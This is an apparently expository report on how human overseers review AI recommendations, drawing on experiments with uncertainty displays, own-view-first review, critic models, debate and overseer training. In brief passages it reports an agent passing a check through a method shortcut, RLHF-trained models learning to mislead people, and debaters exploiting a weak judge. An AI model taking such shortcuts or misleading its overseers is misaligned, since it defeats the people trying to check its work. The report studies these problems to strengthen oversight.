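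Prediction sets become less helpful when hard or unfamiliar cases make them large. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) tested 600 people on images with 1,000 possible labels. Sets were no better than simpler displays on easy images, and only small sets had some advantage on unfamiliar ones. For one group of hard, distorted images, the sets contained the right label 90% of the time but averaged 91 labels. The formal guarantee did not apply to these images because they differed from those used to calibrate the sets.

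Prediction sets can also help some groups of people more than others. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which making the sets equally likely to contain the right answer for every group increased the inequality in outcomes, while making them equal in size reduced it. A likely reason is that a model needs larger sets for groups on which it is less accurate, and larger sets are less useful to the person deciding.

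### Hedged wording

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right half the time. For two groups, half of its answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("There is uncertainty, but..."). The researchers hedged both right and wrong answers.

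| What participants saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 33.0% | 11.5% | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| General hedges | 40.1% | 11.3% | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| First-person hedges | 47.8% | 9.8% | 1.24 | 0.67 |

First-person hedges raised overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. The d′ and *c* values calculated here from the study's estimated rates suggest that people also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is surprising because the hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong.

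The hedges may have worked by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Even among unhedged answers, they rejected more wrong ones than people who saw no hedges did, perhaps because the hedges had made them warier of the whole system. Within that group, d′ was about 1.3 for both hedged and unhedged answers, so a hedge on a particular answer mainly lowered the threshold for rejecting it.

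This explanation is tentative because the study found no significant difference between the groups in how often they used other sources, and its separate analysis of right and wrong answers was exploratory. People without the AI did at least as well as any group with it, getting 74.2% of answers right. But the AI was wrong half the time, and few organisations would use such a system.

The exact wording of a model's uncertainty also affects how much people rely on its answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared answers with different openings. People never relied on answers that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", but did so 52% of the time for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". If a model's wording does not track its accuracy, small changes in phrasing could sway an overseer even when the answers are equally accurate. There is some evidence that developers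 can reduce this problem. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which matching a language model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy.

### Disclaimers and highlighted words

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) recruited 400 people to answer logic questions from US law school admission tests and estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers supplied good and bad advice about equally often.

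One group saw only the advice, and a second also saw a reminder to verify it. A third saw the doubtful words in the advice highlighted in red or pink, based on the probability the model had given them. A fourth saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it. The table covers the logic questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| What participants saw | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′ | *c* |
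|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 44% | 34% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| With disclaimer | 56% | 29% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| With highlighting | 62% | 48% | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Answer implied | 63% | 42% | 0.53 | −0.07 |

Highlighting mostly made people reject more advice, both wrong and right. Only the disclaimer significantly improved appropriate reliance, and there are reasons to doubt that this would last. Each group made only about 175 of these decisions, and the disclaimer did not improve appropriate reliance on the jar task. It was also identical on every piece of advice, so it could not show which advice was wrong. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it.

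In their review, Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the cues they examined. In one study, a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a model tends to fail looked more promising.

On the jar task, implying the answer made people less likely to move towards bad advice (57%, down from 85%), but also less likely to move towards good advice (67%, down from 91%). Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had chosen well. On the logic questions, it rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected advice than after they made the right choice.

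Highlighting may work better when it marks a fact that people can easily check. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people used a language model to compare cars. They were more likely to ask a follow-up question about a doubtful figure for cargo space when colour marked it as uncertain. But they rated the search experience lower when colours marked both reliable and doubtful facts (3.7, compared with 4.2 without colours).

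Marking individual words can also have the opposite effect. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw uncertainty marked word by word agreed with the model more, and were more confident in their own answers, than people who saw it marked for each relationship the model described. This may be because people assumed the unmarked words were reliable.

### When a display adds discrimination

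A display of uncertainty can help an overseer tell wrong recommendations from right ones if it shows more uncertainty about the wrong ones. This improves decisions only if the overseer is also more accurate than the model on the uncertain cases or can find out more about them. A confidence score alone gives a doctor no new evidence about the patient, so a hospital could reserve extra time or a specialist's opinion for low-confidence cases.

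A display that shows the same doubt about every recommendation can help overseers tell right recommendations from wrong ones only by getting them to check. If they have no time or nothing to check against, it can only make them accept fewer recommendations, both right and wrong. A coarse band can make them accept more. Accepting fewer may be worthwhile if overseers currently override too rarely, and accepting more may be worthwhile if they override too often.

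An organisation can find out which effect a display has by running the same seeded-error test as for explanations. Each seeded error should appear with the confidence score the model originally gave it. Some of those scores should be high, to test whether the display makes overseers less likely to catch errors with high confidence scores.

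## Checking procedures and help from other models

Showing uncertainty helps only if the overseer then checks the doubtful recommendations, and many people don't. An organisation can instead make checking part of the procedure. It can decide whether overseers see the recommendation before or after they form a view, what they compare it with, and which cases go to someone else.

### Own-view-first review

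In own-view-first review, the overseer studies the case and records a judgment, then sees the model's recommendation and decides whether to change their answer. Researchers call this a form of cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think when they make a decision. It is meant to make the overseer look at the evidence and form an answer to compare with the model's, so it should help people who miss errors because they never looked at the evidence. But people may become attached to the answer they wrote down and reject good advice.

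Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, reported an early positive result. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. When the AI was wrong, people in these three groups picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. People with no AI picked it 49% of the time, so the three procedures recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

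Across all meals, the forcing groups were no more accurate than the others (57% against 56%), which implies that they used the AI's good advice slightly less. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not specifically support having reviewers form their own view first.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested that procedure by itself. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, trainee teachers at a Chinese university chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations contained a teaching error. On those, trainees who answered before seeing the recommendation got both the plan and the reason right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for trainees who saw it first. When the advice was good, the two groups scored 65.2% and 66.2%,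 a difference that could easily be chance.

If the model were right 95% of the time and people behaved as they did in Yan's experiment, then in every 100 cases, reviewers who formed their own view before seeing the advice would make about 0.8 more correct decisions where the advice was wrong and about one fewer where it was right. Overall accuracy would hardly change, so the reason to adopt the procedure would be to catch more of the model's errors, which matters most when those errors are serious.

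### When the model gets worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested having reviewers form their own view first, with a model that began well and then failed. Their 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls the participants physicians, but 37.5% were final-year medical students and 40% were doctors still in training. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had set its recommendations by hand so that 90% were correct for the first ten sounds, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten and none for the last ten.

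Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence in it. They then saw the recommendation and could listen again and change their answer.

Accuracy across both groups fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. Having people form their own view before seeing the recommendation did not help overall. In the last block, the group that did this scored 52.1%, against 64.6% for the group that saw the recommendation first. Every recommendation in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so these figures are also the shares of wrong recommendations that people rejected, compared with 50% expected from random guessing.

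The own-view-first group's first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so the recordings had not become harder. From the second block onwards, accuracy with the AI was lower than this unaided accuracy, so some participants must have written down the right answer and then abandoned it. Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards that the system had got worse, and 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

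Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Confidence in their own first answers had fallen significantly by the third block, but trust in the AI only by the fourth. The advertised 96% may have led them to blame themselves when they and the AI disagreed. This fits the finding in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that less confident people adopted conflicting advice more readily (82% of the time at the lowest confidence and 36% at the highest). Writing down a judgment first may therefore do little to stop people from deferring to the AI if they lack confidence in that judgment.

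The experiment is stronger evidence that own-view-first review failed to help than that it did harm. The 12.5-point gap in the last block is only about 1.7 standard errors, and with 24 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit. The block order never changed, so tiredness may have contributed to the decline. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra sign that something was wrong, so they cannot separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the bad advice. Few real models would fall from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and a real doctor could examine the patient.

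It isn't clear why Yan's trainees benefited and Schlicker's participants did not. The trainees may have benefited because they could reread a written scenario and find the fact that contradicted the recommendation, whereas listening to a faint murmur again may not settle whether it is there. If so, having overseers form their own view first is more promising where they can go back to evidence that resolves a disagreement.

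Even where the procedure does not improve decisions, it produces a useful record. The overseers' first answers show how accurate each of them is without the model, and their later changes show how often they abandon a right answer. The pooled answers can also reveal that a model is failing when no individual notices. Suppose overseers are right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make errors unrelated to the model's. They will disagree with a 90% accurate model in 26% of cases. If the model's accuracy falls to 50%, the disagreement rate will rise to 50%, and if the model is always wrong, to 80%. A hospital that tracked this rate could detect the failure even if its doctors kept switching to the model's answers. It could not do so if the doctors saw the recommendation first, because their first answers would then follow the model's even as its accuracy fell.

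### Source documents

Overseers who form their own view before seeing the model's recommendation rely on what they can already work out. A source document gives them new information, and how much else is shown with it seems to matter. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker had searched the web for each sentence, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of this work, and the researchers compared their results on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident and its verdicts were right only about 60% of the time.

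Some workers saw the search results and selected quotations but not the reasoning or verdict. When the hidden verdict was right, they judged 79.3% of sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for workers with no help. When it was wrong, their 64.0% was not clearly different from the unaided workers' 61.5%. Workers who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached about 86% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong.

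Search results without the selected quotations made no difference. This supports showing overseers the relevant passage of a source instead of a link.

In a later round, however, the quotations no longer helped. Workers from the same pool had become more practised, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the fact-checker's full output made them less accurate than giving them no help at all. An organisation should therefore test an aid again once its overseers have gained experience.

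### A second reader

A second reader is useful to the extent that their mistakes differ from the first reader's. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of photographs of the back of the eye, points out that arbitration can correct an AI's errors only when the human readers do not share them. If two reviewers each independently catch half of a model's errors, together they will catch 75%. If they tend to miss the same errors, the figure could be as low as 50%.

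The two overseers' false alarms also add up. Suppose each overrides 2.4% of the correct recommendations from a model that is 95% accurate, which was the break-even rate for a single overseer. If they work independently, at least one of them will object to 4.7% of those correct recommendations. If either could override the model alone, then in 10,000 cases they would correct about 340 errors and overturn about 450 right answers. Sending their disagreements to a third person is safer.

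A second model is cheaper than a second person, but it may share more of the first model's mistakes than a person would. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a statement was deceptive. The errors of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for the errors of people and models.

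People who had seen a model's work showed less of this independence. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the majority answer of three people was right 36.7% of the time when they worked unaided, but only 20.6% of the time when they had first seen three possible answers from the model. This was even though the researchers had shuffled the answers and hidden which one the model preferred. The comparison was not randomised, but it is a reason to have second readers decide before they see the model's or the first reader's conclusion.

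### Rules for escalation

Few organisations can afford a second reader for every case, so they need a rule for choosing which cases get one. Jain and colleagues based theirs on the confidence of an automated fact-checker. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and counted how often it reached the same verdict. If no more than 62% of the valid runs agreed, people decided. This sent 280 of the 1,918 sentences to people. Their majority vote was right on 71.3% of those sentences, while the fact-checker was right on 60.5%. Accuracy on the whole set rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people also saw the quotations.

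Similar rules have done little elsewhere. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), the improvement over the model alone was only 0.4 percentage points. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which ones. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and reviewer. Even when they picked the best rule for each, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than using the people or the model alone, whichever was better. A perfect rule would have gained more than ten points.

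Before adopting a rule for sending cases to overseers, an organisation should use past cases to check that its overseers are more accurate than the model on the cases they would receive. Besides the model's confidence, the rule can take into account whether an error would be serious, whether the overseer's first answer contradicts the model's, and whether the overseer can find the evidence a recommendation depends on.

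### When the model is better than its overseer

In coding and mathematics, models are now often better than the people who review their work. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematics problem to which OpenAI published a solution in September 2026. Few people could have judged such a solution unaided, and asking reviewers to record their own answer first would be pointless.

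A person who could not find a flaw alone may still recognise it once a second model points it out. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes "critic" models that OpenAI trained to describe faults in computer code. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they also reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as critics did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so the person's main contribution was to reject false criticism.

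A critic may be especially useful against errors of omission, because it makes a specific claim about a line of code or a step in a proof where nobody had flagged an error.

The overseer still has to test that claim. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. A critic finds the fault in 40 of the wrong answers but also invents a fault in 95 of the 950 right ones. An overseer who accepted all 135 criticisms would correct 40 answers and spoil 95. A seeded-error test for someone who works with a critic should therefore include false criticisms.

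### Debate

In debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model judges between them. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on debate and reports mixed results from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Kenton and colleagues found that without this advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

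Two more recent experiments compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, which might be right or wrong. One, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), used claims about COVID-19. In the other, Carro and colleagues used little-known developments in science and technology, and chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

| Experiment | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
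|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, judges with mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Science and technology | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Judges who were sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19 also improved after debate, from 62.0% to 69.0%. In both experiments, people improved when they heard both sides, but not when they heard only one.

In the second experiment, debate clearly unsettled false beliefs, but the evidence that it led people to true ones is weaker. The judges chose between two statements, so guessing would have scored 50%. The debate group started below that, and its final score was only about 1.5 standard errors above it, assuming there were 92 judges, as the percentages imply. GPT-5.2, one of the weaker models that Carro and colleagues tested as judges, chose the right statement 85% of the time before it read any debate, so an organisation that only wanted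 accurate answers to these questions would have done better to ask that model.

Combining several people's votes helped. Groups of judges who voted separately went from 43.1% to 62.5% accuracy after reading a debate. In another condition, judges discussed the case together after the debate, which barely changed their accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after).

How a debater argues can also affect judges' verdicts. Liu and colleagues had 369 people each read one AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most versions, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to make them longer, fill them with jargon, include fallacies or exploit first impressions. These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. That figure may overstate the usual effect, because the researchers kept only rewrites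 that had swayed at least one AI judge.

People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each of the four stories always had the same speaking order, so differences between the stories may explain part of this gap. Showing each order to half the reviewers is still an easy precaution.

A model can use rhetorical tricks without being asked to. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training a model on human approval made its wrong answers harder for people to detect. Debate may not remove this problem. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which debaters trained with a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. These findings give an organisation another reason to repeat its seeded-error tests whenever the model changes.

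### What the overseer still needs to know

Models that critique or debate answers reduce how much an overseer needs to know about the answer, but someone still has to frame the question. If neither side of a debate has the right answer, the judge can only choose a wrong one. Automatic checks have a similar limit. They can confirm that a program passes all its tests or that every step of a proof is valid, but a person has to know whether the tests and the theorem were the right ones.

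The overseer must also be able to settle a disputed point by checking evidence rather than hearing more argument. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people whose explanations focused on physical evidence named the culprit correctly 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on matters such as motive. Careful people may be more likely to mention physical evidence, so this does not prove that directing people to it would help. Overseers can take the same approach in other work. If two models disagree about whether a program handles leap years, a reviewer who could not have written the program can run it with 29 February as the input. The reviewer needs to know enough to find an input for which the two models predict different results.

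When an overseer can check neither side, they need to recognise that they have heard a persuasive argument but verified nothing. Carro and colleagues' judges had some sense of this. Those who reported at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. But they accounted for only 28% of the judgments. An organisation that acted only on these verdicts would need another way to decide nearly three-quarters of its cases, such as asking an outside expert or not relying on the model.

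### Overseeing an agent's work

An agent is a model that plans a task and carries it out in many steps, using other software. Its overseer receives a finished analysis or program, parts of which may be wrong, instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to describe how hard such work is to review.

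In one task, the laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the figures fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. A less typical fly would have given a wrong answer. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had done the work.

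Reading everything an agent did is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a case in which researchers asked a system of five agents which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long. Passi and Singh argue that asking the agent to explain itself is no substitute for reading the log, because its explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

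An overseer with subject knowledge can look for a few telling signs instead. One of the biologists knew that a walking fly's left and right legs alternate. If a plot of their positions did not show this, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But a plot can look right even when the data contain an error. Some programming languages number items from zero and others from one, and an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. To catch this, the overseer has to know about the risk and check a few labels against the video.

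Overseers can make this easier by deciding, before the agent starts, which intermediate results it must hand over. A table of each fly's average speed would probably have made the shortcut obvious. But overseers can specify only so much. The laboratory's researchers debated how detailed their instructions should be, because an agent with too little guidance chooses its own methods, while a person who spells out every step has already done much of the work.

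Passi and Singh's fieldwork shows how such errors can escape notice but not how often reviewers catch them. An organisation could measure this by giving its reviewers finished work with known faults. The set could include work in which the final figure is right but the method is wrong, because a reviewer who checks only the figure will miss those faults.

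## Training overseers to find errors

A checking procedure can make an overseer look at the evidence, but the overseer still has to be able to recognise an error. Organisations usually use training to develop this ability. There are several kinds of training, each of which should have a different effect.

| Training | What it should change |
|---|---|
| General lessons about AI ("AI literacy") | The overseer knows that a fluent, confident answer can be wrong |
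| Warnings about automation bias | The overseer checks more often |
| Practice with a model's errors | The overseer expects errors and has some experience of finding them |
| Lessons on where this model fails | The overseer knows which recommendations to check |
| Feedback on the overseer's own decisions | The overseer knows when their own judgment is better than the model's |

General lessons are probably what most organisations will offer to meet the AI Act's literacy duty, and they have the least evidence behind them.

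### General lessons about AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. In a trial from June to August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual resources. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

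| | Suggestions without planted errors | Errors planted in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The first row shows a score for reasoning, not the share of patients diagnosed correctly. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed them, and sensible next steps.

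The averages include three cases in which neither group's suggestion contained a planted error. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. The physicians could also ignore ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% consulted it.

The trial shows that physicians with 20 hours of training are still susceptible to wrong advice, but not whether the training helped, because every physician had taken the course. If untrained physicians would also have lost 14 points, the training made no difference, but if they would have lost 30, it cut the loss by about half.

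*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that trained physicians scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. The paper concludes that this underscores the need for AI education, but both groups had the training, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of training. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who used it, so the course had not taught them to get the full benefit of the model's advice.

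The other trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained physicians suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each suggestion, based on the average rating from three different language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Trained physicians evidently still made errors that a display could reduce, but the overall score does not show whether those who saw it rejected more wrong suggestions or accepted more right ones.

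In a randomised experiment, a narrower lesson changed how people used a model but not how well they decided. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Sixty people ranked items by usefulness in survival scenarios, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final version. When a person's first ranking contained more wrong items, so did the model's advice.

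Everyone then watched a video about AI and sycophancy. One group learned general tips for writing prompts, while the other learned how to avoid sycophancy, for example by leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for critical evaluation. The odds that the model repeated a wrong item at the same rank were about three-quarters lower in the second group than in the first. But the model did not repeat significantly fewer wrong items overall, and the final rankings were no more accurate. Because both groups watched the introductory video, the experiment did not test the effect of general lessons against no lessons.

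Overseers who form their own judgment before seeing the model's recommendation should record that judgment where the model cannot read it, because the model may otherwise simply repeat it.

### Warnings about automation bias

*Automation bias and errors* (2000) also reports a second experiment with the flight simulation, in which Skitka tested warnings. Unlike the first, it included a comparison group. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs and received one of three sets of instructions. As before, the automated aid gave six wrong instructions and failed to announce six events.

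| What students learned before the flight | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and people tend to make two kinds of error with such aids | 2.59 |

Students who were warned about how people go wrong followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than those who were told only that they could check. Ordering students to check made no clear difference by itself, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen. Explaining to reviewers how people go wrong therefore seems to do more than telling them they must verify the model's output, and a compliance department should not expect much from the order alone.

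The warning had no effect on missed events. Students missed 1.85 of the six on average, with no significant difference between any groups. This may be because the aid gave them nothing to check, as when a screening tool misses a cancer.

Working in pairs did not reduce either kind of error. In each pair, the second student was supposed to help monitor the flight while solving up to 75 multiplication problems. This setup resembles working with a busy colleague, but not having a second reader examine each case separately.

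*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result fits this conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate, since warned students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The result also suggests that a warning can reduce the bias, at least for a short time. The students flew immediately after the warning, so the experiment does not show whether it would still work after six months on the job. Skitka also gives no figures for correct instructions in this experiment, so the warning may have made students more likely to reject those too.

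### Practice with a model's errors

People who have heard that a system can fail may behave differently once they have seen it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) compared hearing about failures with seeing them. They taught engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The students first spent four hours learning to find and fix faults by hand. On another day they practised with an automated aid that sounded an alarm, diagnosed each fault and recommended a repair.

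The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During practice, the aid worked perfectly for one group and missed two of ten faults for the other. The researchers told the students in the second group how many faults they had detected.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures during practice. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second missed it. The first group had apparently learned from one failure during the test what the second had learned during practice. Overseers can learn this in a simulator without the risk of harming a patient, which they might do if they learned it at work.

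The practice did not help with the last fault, which the aid misdiagnosed. About three-quarters of the students carried out the wrong repair, and the two groups did equally badly. The practice had taught students to watch for missing alarms but not to doubt a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during practice. Those students later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly but watched the system no more closely when the aid was silent. Practice therefore has to include each kind of failure that the overseer is supposed to catch.

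More checking would have prevented most, but not all, of the wrong repairs. On the nine earlier faults, students who went on to reject the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings on average, compared with 49% for students who accepted it. But about a fifth of those who accepted it had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. They either did not understand the readings or did not act on them, so telling them to check more would not have helped.

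The analysis included only 23 students, who were tested on the same day they practiced, but a drop from 80% to 18% is hard to attribute to chance. Some medical writers already recommend this kind of training. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a clinical review, suggests simulations with intentionally wrong AI advice but does not test them.

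### Lessons on where a model fails

An overseer who knows that a model does badly on night-time images, for example, can spend time on those and accept most of its other answers. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tried to teach people such patterns through examples. Online workers answered questions about passages of text with an AI's help. After each practice question, they learned whether they and the AI had been right, saw what similar questions had in common, and wrote down a rule about when to trust the AI.

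About half of the participants correctly worked out where the AI went wrong, and this group did better afterwards. Engineers Ireland reports that even they were right only 63% of the time and did not always follow their own rules. They may have been more careful from the start, so the lesson may not explain all of their advantage.

Since so many people had failed to find the pattern, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used software to find it for them. The method has four steps:

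1. Collect cases with known answers, and record how people decide them alone and when they rely on the model.
2. Group similar cases and look for groups in which people rely on the model too much or too little.
3. Have a language model describe each group in words, and correct the description using similar cases that do not belong to the group.
4. Teach each description as a rule, with practice cases and feedback.

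MIT News gives the example "ignore AI when it is a highway during the night".

A rule for a group of cases is worth teaching only if it would improve overseers' decisions. Suppose overseers using the model judge 60 of 100 night-time highway images correctly. If they would get 80 right without it, a rule to ignore the model on these images would gain 20 correct answers, but if they would get only 50 right, the rule would lose 10, however bad the model is at night. The trainer therefore needs to know how well overseers do on these cases with and without the model, as well as where the model is weak. An organisation that uses own-view-first review already has most of the data it needs.

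In the main experiment, people looked for traffic lights in unclear images taken from a car. Trained participants were 5.2% more accurate than untrained ones. Both groups had information about the overall accuracy of people and the AI, so the gain must have come from something more specific. The training combined rules, practice and feedback, any of which could have produced the gain.

In the second experiment, which used multiple-choice questions from a standard test for language models, the training had no effect. Showing people the software's advice on when to use the AI, without any training, made their answers worse. The training may have failed here because a highway at night is easy to recognise, whereas a question the model will get wrong may look like any other. If so, this kind of training suits models whose failures have a visible cause, such as a poor image, a rare type of patient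 or a missing document.

A list of known failures also goes out of date. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) points out that people commonly have to use AI on data unlike any it has processed before. Overseers who memorize a few rules might become less careful when none of them applies, so they also need practice with errors that the rules don't describe.

### Feedback on the overseer's own decisions

People can notice that a model has changed their mind without knowing whether the change was right. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then had them work through a diagnostic case with a chatbot. The students ranked the possible diagnoses before and after using it. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than the remaining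 students did, so the ratings did not show whether it had made a student more or less accurate. Because every student attended the lecture, the study cannot show whether the lecture prevented any loss of accuracy.

Those 26 students could learn from feedback what they did not notice on their own, but the evidence that feedback improves decisions is weak. The re-analysis by Berger and colleagues found only a hint of a benefit. Bahner's practice sessions and Mozannar's lessons both included feedback, but neither experiment tested its effect separately.

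An overall score probably won't help an overseer much, because it doesn't show which kind of mistake they tend to make. Suppose two overseers each get 34 of 40 practice cases right. One abandoned five right answers after seeing wrong advice, and the other rejected five right recommendations. The first needs more confidence in their own judgment and the second needs less, but both score 85%. A trainer can show them the difference by having them record their own answer in each practice case before they see the recommendation.

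### How many practice cases should be wrong

Overseers need errors to practise on, so trainers have a reason to include many. But practice also teaches overseers how often to expect an error. Bahner and colleagues cite studies in which a single failure sharply reduced people's trust in a system. Telling overseers the model's real accuracy cannot fully correct the impression they form in training. Mozannar and colleagues describe an experiment in which stated accuracy affected people's trust at first, but the effect faded quickly once people had seen how the model performed.

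Suppose an overseer has a d′ of 2 and practises on yes-or-no cases, half of which the model gets wrong. The most accurate threshold for that mix is zero. The overseer then starts work with a model that is right 95% of the time. The table uses the signal detection formulas to show what could go wrong in 1,000 cases.

| Override threshold | Errors corrected, out of 50 | Right recommendations overturned, out of 950 | Accuracy of final decisions |
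|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from half-wrong practice (*c* = 0) | 42 | 151 | 84.1% |
| Most accurate for the job (*c* = 1.47) | 16 | 6 | 96.0% |

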